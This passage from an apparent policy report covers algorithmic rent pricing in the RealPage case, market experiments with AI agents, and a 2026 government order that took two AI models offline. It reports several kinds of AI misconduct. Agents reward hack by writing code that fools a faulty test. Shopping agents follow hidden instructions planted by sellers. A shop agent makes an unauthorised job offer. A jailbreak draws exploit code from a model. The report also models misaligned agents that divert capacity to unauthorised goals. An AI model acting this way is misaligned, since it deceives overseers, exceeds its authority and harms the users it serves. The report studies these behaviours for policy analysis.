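RealPage is the largest US supplier of software that recommends rents for apartment buildings. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025.

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes agreements between people and companies, so the government did not have to prove that algorithms had colluded by themselves. Competing landlords signed contracts with RealPage, supplied confidential data on leases and applications, and received rent recommendations based on one another's data. They also discussed pricing at meetings that RealPage organised. According to the complaint, the software would not recommend a rent below a floor calculated from competitors' data, but it could recommend one above the corresponding ceiling.

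Prosecutors and RealPage disagree about how its software affected rents. ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation preceded the lawsuits, reports that prosecutors cited a landlord who raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software. RealPage's lawyer said the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer empty apartments. One landlord's increases can't settle the disagreement, because those rents might have risen without the software.

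RealPage settled in November 2025. Its main obligations are:

- When the software recommends a rent, it may not use competitors' confidential data, with narrow exceptions.
- RealPage may train its models on confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- Existing models may not estimate effects for areas smaller than a state, and future models trained on such data may not go below the national level.
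- Any limit on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases, and each landlord must set it individually.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months, and the government may inspect the software's code.

The settlement lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four. Newsday reports that RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing. According to WSOC-TV, a judge approved the settlement in 2026, while North Carolina's own case continued. The approval came in May, more than three and a half years after ProPublica's investigation.

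Several landlords have settled too. Courthouse News reports that Greystar, which manages over 820,000 apartments, agreed to pay nine states $7 million. LivCor reached a deal for the same amount, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). In July 2026 the Justice Department filed a proposed settlement with another landlord, Willow Bridge. It again based its claim on landlords' licences for shared software and the data they supplied to that software.

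Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project quoted in Common Dreams, called the RealPage settlement a sham because landlords can also fix prices with public data. The law firm Morris, Manning & Martin also expected little to change, but welcomed this. In *Rent Price Fixing?* (2025), the firm told landlords they could mostly carry on as usual.

Evidence from Denmark gives Hepner's objection some support. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual concrete producers charged, hoping to help buyers. Svend Albæk and colleagues (1997) found that prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, probably because each producer could now see when another undercut it. Year-old rental data are less useful for detecting undercutting, since they don't include this week's discounts. But a model can still use them to estimate how tenants respond to higher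 rents, and that response may change slowly.

### The New York and California laws

Two states changed their laws while the RealPage case was under way. New York's law, signed in October 2025, took effect on 15 December. It covers software that collects rents or similar data from two or more landlords, processes the data with an algorithm and recommends rents or lease terms. Landlords who knowingly or recklessly use such software can be liable. Unlike the RealPage settlement, the law doesn't exempt public data.

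RealPage sued New York in November 2025, arguing that its recommendations are speech protected by the US Constitution. That argument could apply well beyond rents, because most pricing software recommends prices that sellers can accept or reject.

California's law, AB 325, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to every industry. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to influence prices. The law bans using one as part of an illegal agreement, or pressuring someone else into adopting the prices it recommends. It also makes it easier to start a case, because plaintiffs must describe a plausible agreement but no longer have to rule out at the start that the companies acted independently.

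Neither California's law nor New York's clearly covers the agents that Fish and colleagues studied. Suppose two shops each ask a chatbot to set their prices and show it the other's public prices. In California, the chatbot might count as a common pricing algorithm, but using it would still be legal without an agreement or pressure. New York's law applies only to housing.

### What an enforcer has to observe

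There are four broad ways to act against high prices set by software. They differ mainly in the evidence they require.

| Remedy | What the enforcer must observe | Does it reach agents that learn separately? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of agreement | Messages, meetings or contracts | No |
| Limits on shared data | Which data the software uses | Not if public prices are enough |
| Audits of algorithms | The model, its instructions and its past data | Yes |
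| Liability for outcomes | Prices, costs and a competitive benchmark | Yes |

Requiring proof of an agreement protects companies that have done nothing wrong, and there is evidence that price-fixing cases can lower prices. Michael Block, Frederick Nold and Joseph Sidak (1981) found that American bakers' markups on bread fell after the Justice Department brought such cases. Those bakers could stop conspiring, but a shopkeeper whose AI agent has learned to avoid price wars may have no conspiracy to end and may not know there is a problem. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it would not.

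Limits on shared data are easier to check, because an inspector can trace which data enter a program without understanding its strategy, but the closest precedent is discouraging. In 1992 the Justice Department sued eight airlines for using a shared fare database to signal planned price rises to one another. The airlines accepted a settlement that restricted such announcements. Amalia Miller (2010) found that fares fell during the investigation but rose again after the settlement. The airlines may have been more cautious during the investigation, or may have found other ways to coordinate. It is too early to know whether the RealPage settlement has lowered rents.

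Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities obtain a company's algorithm and test it in a copy of its market, which they could never do with a human manager. An auditor could force one program to cut its price and check whether the other responds with punishment.

The auditor would have to test a program with the programs it had learned to price against, though. Calvano and colleagues' programs coordinated poorly when first paired with a new one, so an auditor who tested one company's program alone might wrongly clear it. For a language model, the auditor would also need the exact version, its instructions and its saved notes. Reading the notes would not be enough, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the plans that Fish and colleagues collected mentioned a price war, although the agents charged high prices throughout. German supervisors who approved banks' risk models similarly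 missed a bias that was hard to see in any single model. There is not yet evidence that audits of pricing algorithms have lowered prices in a real market.

Under liability for outcomes, a company would be responsible if its prices stayed too far above the competitive level, regardless of how it set them or what the agent or its owner intended. The company would then have a reason to test its agent before using it and to choose instructions that produced lower prices.

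The competitive price is hard to know. Calvano and colleagues could calculate it because they had set the market's costs and demand. An official who thought a unit cost 0.90 to make, when it cost 1, would put the competitive price at about 1.38. Two competitors charging the true competitive price of 1.47 would then appear to be overcharging by about 7%.

European law already contains a limited version of this remedy, since it forbids a dominant company to charge excessive prices. In 2021 the drug company Aspen agreed to cut its European prices for six cancer medicines by an average of 73%, after the European Commission found that its prices exceeded costs by almost 300%. An outcome rule can therefore lower prices a lot, but this case was unusually clear and still took nearly four years. The rule would be harder to apply to four competitors with moderately high prices than to a single dominant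 seller like Aspen.

Companies could also treat a published limit as a target. Christopher Knittel and Victor Stango (2003) studied American credit cards in the 1980s, when many states capped interest rates, and found that the caps sometimes helped banks settle on the same high rate. AI agents with access to the legal maximum could also settle on the same high price. An authority could make this harder by comparing a company's prices with those in similar markets instead of announcing a fixed limit, but honest companies would then be less sure what they were allowed to charge.

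## Markets of AI agents: what experiments and models show about discipline and design

Firms may give AI agents other jobs besides setting prices. Since 2025, researchers have tested agents at shopping, running a business and building on one another's work. Steering the economy would be much easier if competition corrected bad agents without a regulator's help. A company whose agents waste its money should lose business to more efficient rivals.

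The evidence that markets discipline AI agents is weak so far. Sellers compete on whatever buyers respond to, and AI buyers strongly favour whichever seller answers first. Most people whose agents bargained badly for them didn't notice. In a theoretical model, market prices restrain agents with the wrong goal, but the restraint can fail when the agents' behaviour puts the whole economy at risk.

### Agents that shop

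*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents acted for both customers and businesses. For example, a customer might want a particular dish from a Mexican restaurant with outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches a directory, messages restaurants about their menus and amenities, receives offers and pays for one. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

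The researchers scored each purchase with a simple formula:

customer's gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price, so a meal that usually costs $20 is worth $40. An agent that buys it for $18 gains $22, but one that pays $15 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer asked for loses $15.

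When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain. Agents did worse when they had to search on their own. The leading models still beat a shopper who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignores its amenities.

Showing agents 100 search results instead of three lowered customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

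Agents also accepted the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases, and rarely accepted the third. A restaurant in such a market could gain more by replying a second sooner than by offering better food or lower prices.

Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that mistakes cancel out among many buyers only if they are independent, so prices may stop reflecting what people want when AI agents share the same mistakes. If every model were biased toward quick replies, businesses would invest in faster replies that no customer had asked for, which would be a small-scale example of drift.

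Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses try to deceive customers' agents by inventing awards, claiming that nearby restaurants had hygiene problems, or hiding instructions to the agents in their descriptions. These tactics almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the hidden instructions often led agents to send every payment to the dishonest business.

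All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may shop better. But the simulated businesses never learned which tricks worked on which agents, as real sellers would, and so never used those tricks more.

### Agents that run a shop or bargain for people

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on a real shop in the company's office, where an agent running on Anthropic's Claude model chose the stock, found suppliers and set prices. The first version lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent. With newer models and better tools, the shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks.

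One of the most effective changes was a fixed procedure that required the agent to look up an item's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. A second agent, installed as chief executive to impose discipline, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was installed, but refunds tripled, and it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Both agents ran on the same model and, Anthropic notes, shared many blind spots. Catalini and colleagues had warned that this problem could arise when AI checks AI.

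The shop's owner could see from its accounts that something was wrong and fixed some of it, but people who use an agent to bargain may get no sign of a problem.

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings, with $100 each to spend. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without anyone approving them first. Anthropic also secretly ran versions of the market in which each participant had a 50% chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

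For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference.

Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred their results from the weaker one.

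The participants were volunteers at an AI company trading mostly cheap items, and someone selling a house would probably check more carefully. But competition can drive out bad agents only if customers can recognise them, and a person who gets $38 for a bike doesn't find out that it would have sold for $65 in another market.

### How cheating spreads among agents

Agents that work in teams can also learn bad habits from one another, such as reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, which is Goodhart's law applied to a single task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

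Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one incorrect test, which correct code always failed. Under the instructions, agents could not tailor their code to the tests and had to report any task they could not complete. An honest agent therefore failed the test or reported the task, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of everyone's earlier code, where an automatic check had labelled each piece as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

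Vaid tried several ways to stop the spread. The results below come from different experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat labelled as accepted | 96% |
| The same, plus a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater | 68% |
| An accepted cheat, plus a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, plus the same warning | 20% |
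| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The reviewer let through only one of 172 cheats. But other agents can still learn how to pass the test from a rejected cheat left in the file. Warnings worked far better before the system had accepted the cheat, so a regulator who relied on them would have to act early.

In another experiment, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted cheater was enough to start cheating spreading. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, but only to 12% if honest agents posted warnings. When the networks moved on to a second problem, every agent followed the rules. Cheating was more persistent within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not.

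All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and most experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

So choosing a different model did more than any of the measures in the table, but competition might discourage that choice. Suppose two software companies bid for the same work, and the customer checks only whether the code passes the tests. The company with the honest agent reports a problem, while its competitor gets paid for delivering code that passes.

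### How prices could restrain an agent with the wrong goal

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks whether market prices alone could restrain such agents. In the model, each firm gives an agent a fixed amount of AI capacity. The agent puts an amount *a* into useful work and diverts the rest, *b*, to an unauthorised task, such as passing performance tests without delivering the software. The owner knows what the agent wants but can't control how it uses the capacity. The agent tries to maximise:

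m × profit + ψ × log(1 + b/b₀)

Here m is the share of profits that firms expect to keep after a possible economy-wide loss, and ψ is how much the agent cares about its unauthorised score. The logarithm means that each extra unit of diverted capacity adds less to the score, and b₀ sets how quickly this happens. An agent that diverts some of its capacity will split it so that the last unit is worth the same in either use:

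m × γ × Y / a = ψ / (b₀ + b)

Y is total output, and γ is the percentage by which output rises when useful AI work rises by 1%. Pinter sets γ at 0.2 in the main example.

If agents everywhere cut their useful work by half, workers have less AI to work with, so firms want fewer workers, and wages fall until everyone has a job again. In the example, output and wages both fall by 13%. But one more unit of useful AI work becomes worth 74% more, because such work is scarcer and the workers needed alongside it are cheaper. An agent that cares about profit will therefore move some capacity back to useful work.

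Prices therefore do restrain the agents, but partly by lowering people's wages. Lower wages are the smaller part of the effect, since the extra unit would still have been worth 59% more if wages had stayed the same.

AI agents can behave better without making people better off. In one variant of the model, automation reduces the share of tasks that require workers from 65% to 55%. Useful AI work becomes more rewarding, and diversion falls from 11% to 7% of capacity. Output rises by 5%, but wages fall by 11%.

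### How a shared risk can undo the restraint

Diverted capacity can also harm other firms. Pinter cites the incident of July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In the model, the chance of a loss that hits the whole economy rises with total diversion, X:

chance of loss = 1 − e^(−ξX)

where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. The loss destroys profits but leaves the agents' scores untouched, since an agent can get credit for passing a test today even if its firm loses the income later. When a loss becomes more likely, useful work is therefore less rewarding compared with the score. Agents divert more, which makes a loss more likely still. If the scores shrank in the same proportion as profits, this feedback loop would disappear.

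In Pinter's example, the loop is strong enough that the same economy, with the same agents, can settle in either of two states. This result assumes that a loss would destroy 99% of output, an extreme value chosen for illustration.

| | Low diversion | High diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Output before any loss (100 = no diversion) | 99 | 66 |
| Chance of the loss | 14% | 99% |

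Agents who expect little diversion expect to keep their profits, so they find useful work worth doing, while those who expect a lot of diversion expect to lose their profits and may as well chase the score. Both expectations are self-fulfilling. A third solution exists at 35%, but a small change in expectations would push the economy away from it.

In both columns ψ is 0.023. The low-diversion state disappears if ψ rises above about 0.027, and the high-diversion state disappears only if ψ falls below about 0.017, a cut of more than a quarter. The model doesn't describe how an economy moves between the two states, but its results suggest that leaving the high-diversion state could take a much larger correction than staying in the low-diversion one.

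Pinter's model leaves out a danger that Vaid's results suggest. It keeps ψ fixed, so agents influence one another only through prices and risk. If agents also grew more willing to cheat after seeing others rewarded for it, ψ would rise with total diversion, and the economy could pass a tipping point more easily.

An earlier model by the economists Ely and Szentes, which Hadfield and Koh describe, is more pessimistic about competition. In it, AI systems can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some copies multiply faster than others, and buyers can't reliably tell which. The faster-multiplying ones take over, until AI is producing only more AI and human consumption falls to zero. In Pinter's model, the agents' goals can't change in this way, which is one reason prices might restrain them.

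### When a cut in AI capacity helps, and when it hurts

Firms may buy too much AI capacity because each owner assumes that another unit won't change wages or the risk of a loss. But when every firm expands, they compete for the same workers and wages rise. Higher wages make useful work less profitable, so agents divert more of the new capacity and the risk of a loss rises. In Pinter's one-sector example, firms install 1 unit of capacity, while people would be best off with about 0.86. No firm gains by cutting back alone, so a government would have to coordinate the cut.

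The result can reverse when there are two sectors. In Pinter's example, one sector makes software and the other makes devices that need it. The software agents divert 61% of their capacity and the device agents almost none. If device makers install more AI, they produce more devices, and software becomes relatively scarce. Its price rises, which makes useful work more rewarding for the software agents, so they divert less. This drop more than offsets the extra diversion among device makers. Cutting AI capacity in devices would therefore leave people worse off, while cutting it in software would help.

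The same applies to a charge on capacity. A small charge on the software sector raises welfare, and one on the device sector lowers it. A charge on both raises welfare slightly less than one on software alone, but it raised welfare in all 27 variants that Pinter tried. An official who can't tell which sector's agents are diverting more might reasonably prefer the common charge.

The argument for expanding AI capacity in devices fails if buyers can easily substitute devices and software for each other, because more devices then no longer raise the price of software enough.

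### Why more checking may not be enough

In another version of the model, owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, which lowers ψ and reduces diversion. Each owner buys checks until the last one just covers its cost at current wages. But if all firms check more, useful production expands and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and undoes part of the improvement. The last check then yields less than it cost, and a lower risk of the common loss may or may not make up the difference.

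Firms do better in the model if they pay for the extra checks by buying slightly less AI capacity. Better-controlled agents make up for the smaller capacity, so useful output hardly changes at first, while diversion and risk both fall. A rule that required more checking without this shift could cost more than it was worth.

All of this is theory, and nobody has measured how much capacity AI agents divert across an economy. To get plausible numbers, Pinter had four AI models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each make three assessments of a hypothetical population of 10,000 software firms. Their central answers imply that agents would divert between 1% and 7% of capacity, that the yearly chance of a common loss would be between 0.1% and 1.3%, and that there would be no second, high-diversion state.

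These figures are reassuring only if the AI models are right about how AI agents behave. Pinter points out that the low diversion is mostly an input that the models supplied. In two of the models' more pessimistic scenarios, the chance of a common loss was about 68% and 83%. One model's ranges also included a combination that would allow the high-diversion state, although the model didn't propose it. Records of what agents do with the computing that firms give them would be better evidence.

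### A separate economy for agents

If governments can't rely on competition, they could change the markets in which agents trade. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. It expects some institutions to become agent-only where agents are faster or cheaper than people. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly at Google DeepMind, calls for protections before that happens, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant.

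They propose a sandbox economy, a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another behind a controlled boundary. The boundary's permeability, meaning how much events on one side affect the other, matters most. A completely sealed market would be useless because its agents could never obtain anything people want. They expect that without deliberate design, a highly permeable agent economy will emerge, in which something like the 2010 flash crash could spread to ordinary businesses.

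Giving agents their own currency could make the boundary less permeable. Suppose agents trade computing time in credits, and firms can exchange at most $10 million of credits for dollars each day. If a faulty agent caused the price of credits to crash, the limit would give officials time to respond before much of the damage reached wages or bank loans. Officials could also tighten the limit to reduce how much land and electricity agents could buy with their earnings from one another. That would directly counter the kind of drift in the freight company example, provided the companies actually kept their earnings in credits.

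Tomašev and colleagues also suggest auctions to settle conflicts between people's agents. If two agents want the same holiday apartment for their users, the one whose user cares less about it could give way in return for credits to spend on something that matters more to that user. Whoever sets the agents' budgets could change how much influence each person has. But equal budgets wouldn't stop better agents from winning better terms, as the Opus agents did in Anthropic's market.

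"Mission economies" would go further and organise agents around a shared goal, such as solving a scientific problem. People could then change what a large part of the agent economy was trying to produce, which they can't do with an interest rate. They would also have to define success so that agents couldn't meet the definition without achieving the goal.

The boundary is hard to maintain because no single company or government controls it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a collective action problem. Each firm gains by letting its agents deal directly with human customers, even if everyone would be safer with a boundary. British lenders and borrowers got round the corset in the 1970s for similar reasons.

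### Registering agents and deciding who is liable

An official can't fine or suspend an AI agent without knowing which agent it is and who answers for it. AI agents have no identity system that would provide this information. Hadfield and Koh point out that governments had to create such systems for people and companies. The Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames in the fourth century BC, partly to collect taxes, and companies today must register before they can sue or be sued.

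One option is to register every agent to a person or company that is liable for everything it does. This would give owners a strong reason to choose careful agents, but it conflicts with existing law, which seldom holds people responsible for what they couldn't foresee or control. Employers and other principals are also usually liable only for acts within the authority they gave, or appeared to give. The shop agent in Project Vend once offered a staff member a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. An instruction as general as "make $1 million" would make it hard to say what an agent was authorised to do.

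The other option is to treat an agent as a legal person, like a company, with assets that a court could seize. Victims could then sue the agent even if no human was at fault. But an owner could leave the agent with very little money and keep the profits elsewhere, unless the law required the agent to hold a minimum amount or carry insurance. Letting agents own assets would also weaken one of the main arguments against gradual disempowerment, that income from AI must go to human owners.

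A register could also record how agents had behaved, so that others could refuse to deal with those that had cheated. Hadfield and Koh warn that permanent records can steer too much business to a few agents with long, clean histories, and that agents might learn to erase or falsify their records. Officials would also have to decide whether an old record still applied when a company retrained an agent or ran a thousand copies of it.

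Governments could also license agents for fields such as law or finance, or allow them to trade only on approved platforms. Licensing would let a regulator set minimum standards for training and testing, and withdraw an agent that failed to meet them.

### Which designs have evidence behind them

There is the most direct evidence for small changes to how agents work, and the least for designs that would give governments the most influence over an agent economy.

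| Design | What people could change | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Early warnings and reversed acceptances | Which behaviour agents copy | Controlled experiments, mostly on one model |
| Shorter lists of search results | How well agents choose | Simulated markets with models from 2025 or earlier |
| Fixed procedures for agents | Pricing and delivery promises | One real shop, with several changes made at once |
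| Charges on AI capacity | How much AI firms install, and in which sectors | Pinter's model only |
| Separate currencies, auctions and missions | What agents can buy and what they work towards | Proposals |
| Registration, liability and licensing | Who pays for harm and which agents may trade | Long use for people and companies, but proposals for agents |

Vaid recommends accepting an agent's work only after it passes hidden tests. This seems sensible, but none of the 17 experiments tested it, or whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared file would stop other agents from copying them.

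Bansal and colleagues published the code for their simulated market, so a regulator could cheaply test some of the larger proposals by adding a register of past behaviour or a separate currency and watching how agents respond. The simulated businesses would first need to be able to learn from one sale to the next, because a rule that works at first may fail once sellers have had time to look for ways round it.

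## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline: control through chokepoints

AI agents need models, chips and electricity. A government that controls one of these can stop agents without understanding how they work or writing rules for how they trade. Such an input is a chokepoint, a scarce good or service that much activity depends on. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two new Anthropic models, and in less than five hours customers everywhere had lost access to them.

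The order was much faster than a rate rise or a competition case. The government got a stricter safety filter and early access to future models in return for lifting the restriction. The order probably had little effect on how much people used AI or what they used it for.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked many requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems.

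On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted the administration.

Accounts of the next day differ. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Officials describe a longer effort. According to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which draws on Politico's reporting, senior officials including the Treasury and Commerce secretaries spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

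Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

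Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. Fable 5 stayed offline, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users at any time. He withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### How a rule about foreigners stopped all use

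Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* explains that under US export law, giving a foreign national access to a controlled item inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A French programmer in Boston therefore needed a licence just as one in Paris did, and so did Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. To be sure of complying, the company had to shut out everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

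Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick gave. One is a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

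The law firm Mayer Brown considers several parts of the order new. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, and it had never used a rule about the intelligence services of named countries to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting people use software remotely is not an export if the company doesn't hand over the underlying technology or code. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests that Commerce may not already have had that authority.

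The letter went out quickly partly because few people had to agree to it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that there was no interagency review and that the law did not require one. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but don't have to approve is-informed letters (S&P Global, 2026).

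### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence they had, and Anthropic said officials never raised this with the company. Kessler later denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said the government had assessed the risks itself.

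Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. By its account, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models found the same flaws when given the same tasks, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

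If those tests are right, the shutdown took almost no capability away from attackers, because they could have used another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who received Amazon's report from Anthropic, also thought the response was far out of proportion. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that defenders of computer systems normally ask.

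Officials had a reason to act before they were certain. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 ran on the same model. A broader jailbreak could have enabled a lot of harm within a week. The five-second trading halt in 2010 also worked before anyone knew what had gone wrong. This reasoning supports a pause of a few days while experts test the jailbreak, but it less easily justifies 18 days with no published evidence.

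Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and sends them to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints that Fable 5 had also stopped answering basic biology questions.

### Was the government punishing Anthropic?

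The government and Anthropic were already in a dispute. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Anthropic is challenging in court. Sacks denied that the dispute had any connection with the June order. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who couldn't tell whether the government was attacking Anthropic or was just extremely hawkish about security.

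Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its technology was. The company agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair process that Congress has set out in law.

Two Republicans and two Democrats in the House asked Lutnick for details that such a process would normally provide. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked, among other things, whether other models had the same capability, whether Commerce had judged them by the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. Without published answers, nobody outside the government can tell whether it would have treated another company the same way, and other developers can't tell what they should fix.

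The uncertainty may still have made companies more obedient. On 2 June, ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an explicitly voluntary executive order inviting developers to give the government new models up to 30 days before release. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to partners vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the government had put pressure on the company. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, and adds that the administration reportedly finalised its rules in August without publishing them.

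Large developers might come to like this arrangement. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, which covers the executive order but predates the letter to Anthropic, warns that officials can use chokepoints to reward allies and punish enemies. It expects the leading companies to help write the rules and use them to keep out smaller competitors. If that happened, the government would have more power over AI developers, but the public might not.

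### What the shutdown cost users

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June. Its developers include Canadians working in Canada, and the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also lost access while testing the models.

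Legion's claim is hard to accept in full. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, Anthropic's other models kept working, and Legion's competitors had lost Fable 5 too.

The best data on switching come from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) compares model developers' shares of the text that customers sent through it.

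| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took Anthropic's customers. But Z.ai, a Chinese company, released a strong and cheap new model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June, four days after the order, and would have gained customers anyway. DeepSeek and Google also lost share, although nobody had shut down their models. Total traffic grew by about a third in June, so Anthropic's traffic in the last week was still more than a fifth higher than in the week before Fable 5 came out.

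The daily figures show that some customers can switch models quickly. Traffic to an older model, GLM-5.1, jumped from about 63 billion tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text) to 345 billion on 17 June, then fell to 67 billion by 19 June as customers moved to the new version. Some of this switching may have been automatic.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical, because they have chosen a service built for switching between models. Banks and hospitals that have tested one model for months would move more slowly, but few of them could have come to depend on Fable 5 after three days. Even after it returned, Fable 5 brought in only 11% of Anthropic's revenue from businesses, according to spending data in Gizmodo's *Businesses Are Shunning Anthropic's Fable 5 for Cheaper Models*. The June order is therefore weak evidence of how disruptive it would be to withdraw a model that companies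 had used for two years.

### Chips, cloud services, electricity and permits

Model access is one of several inputs that someone could restrict.

| Input | Who can restrict it | What stops | Likely way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
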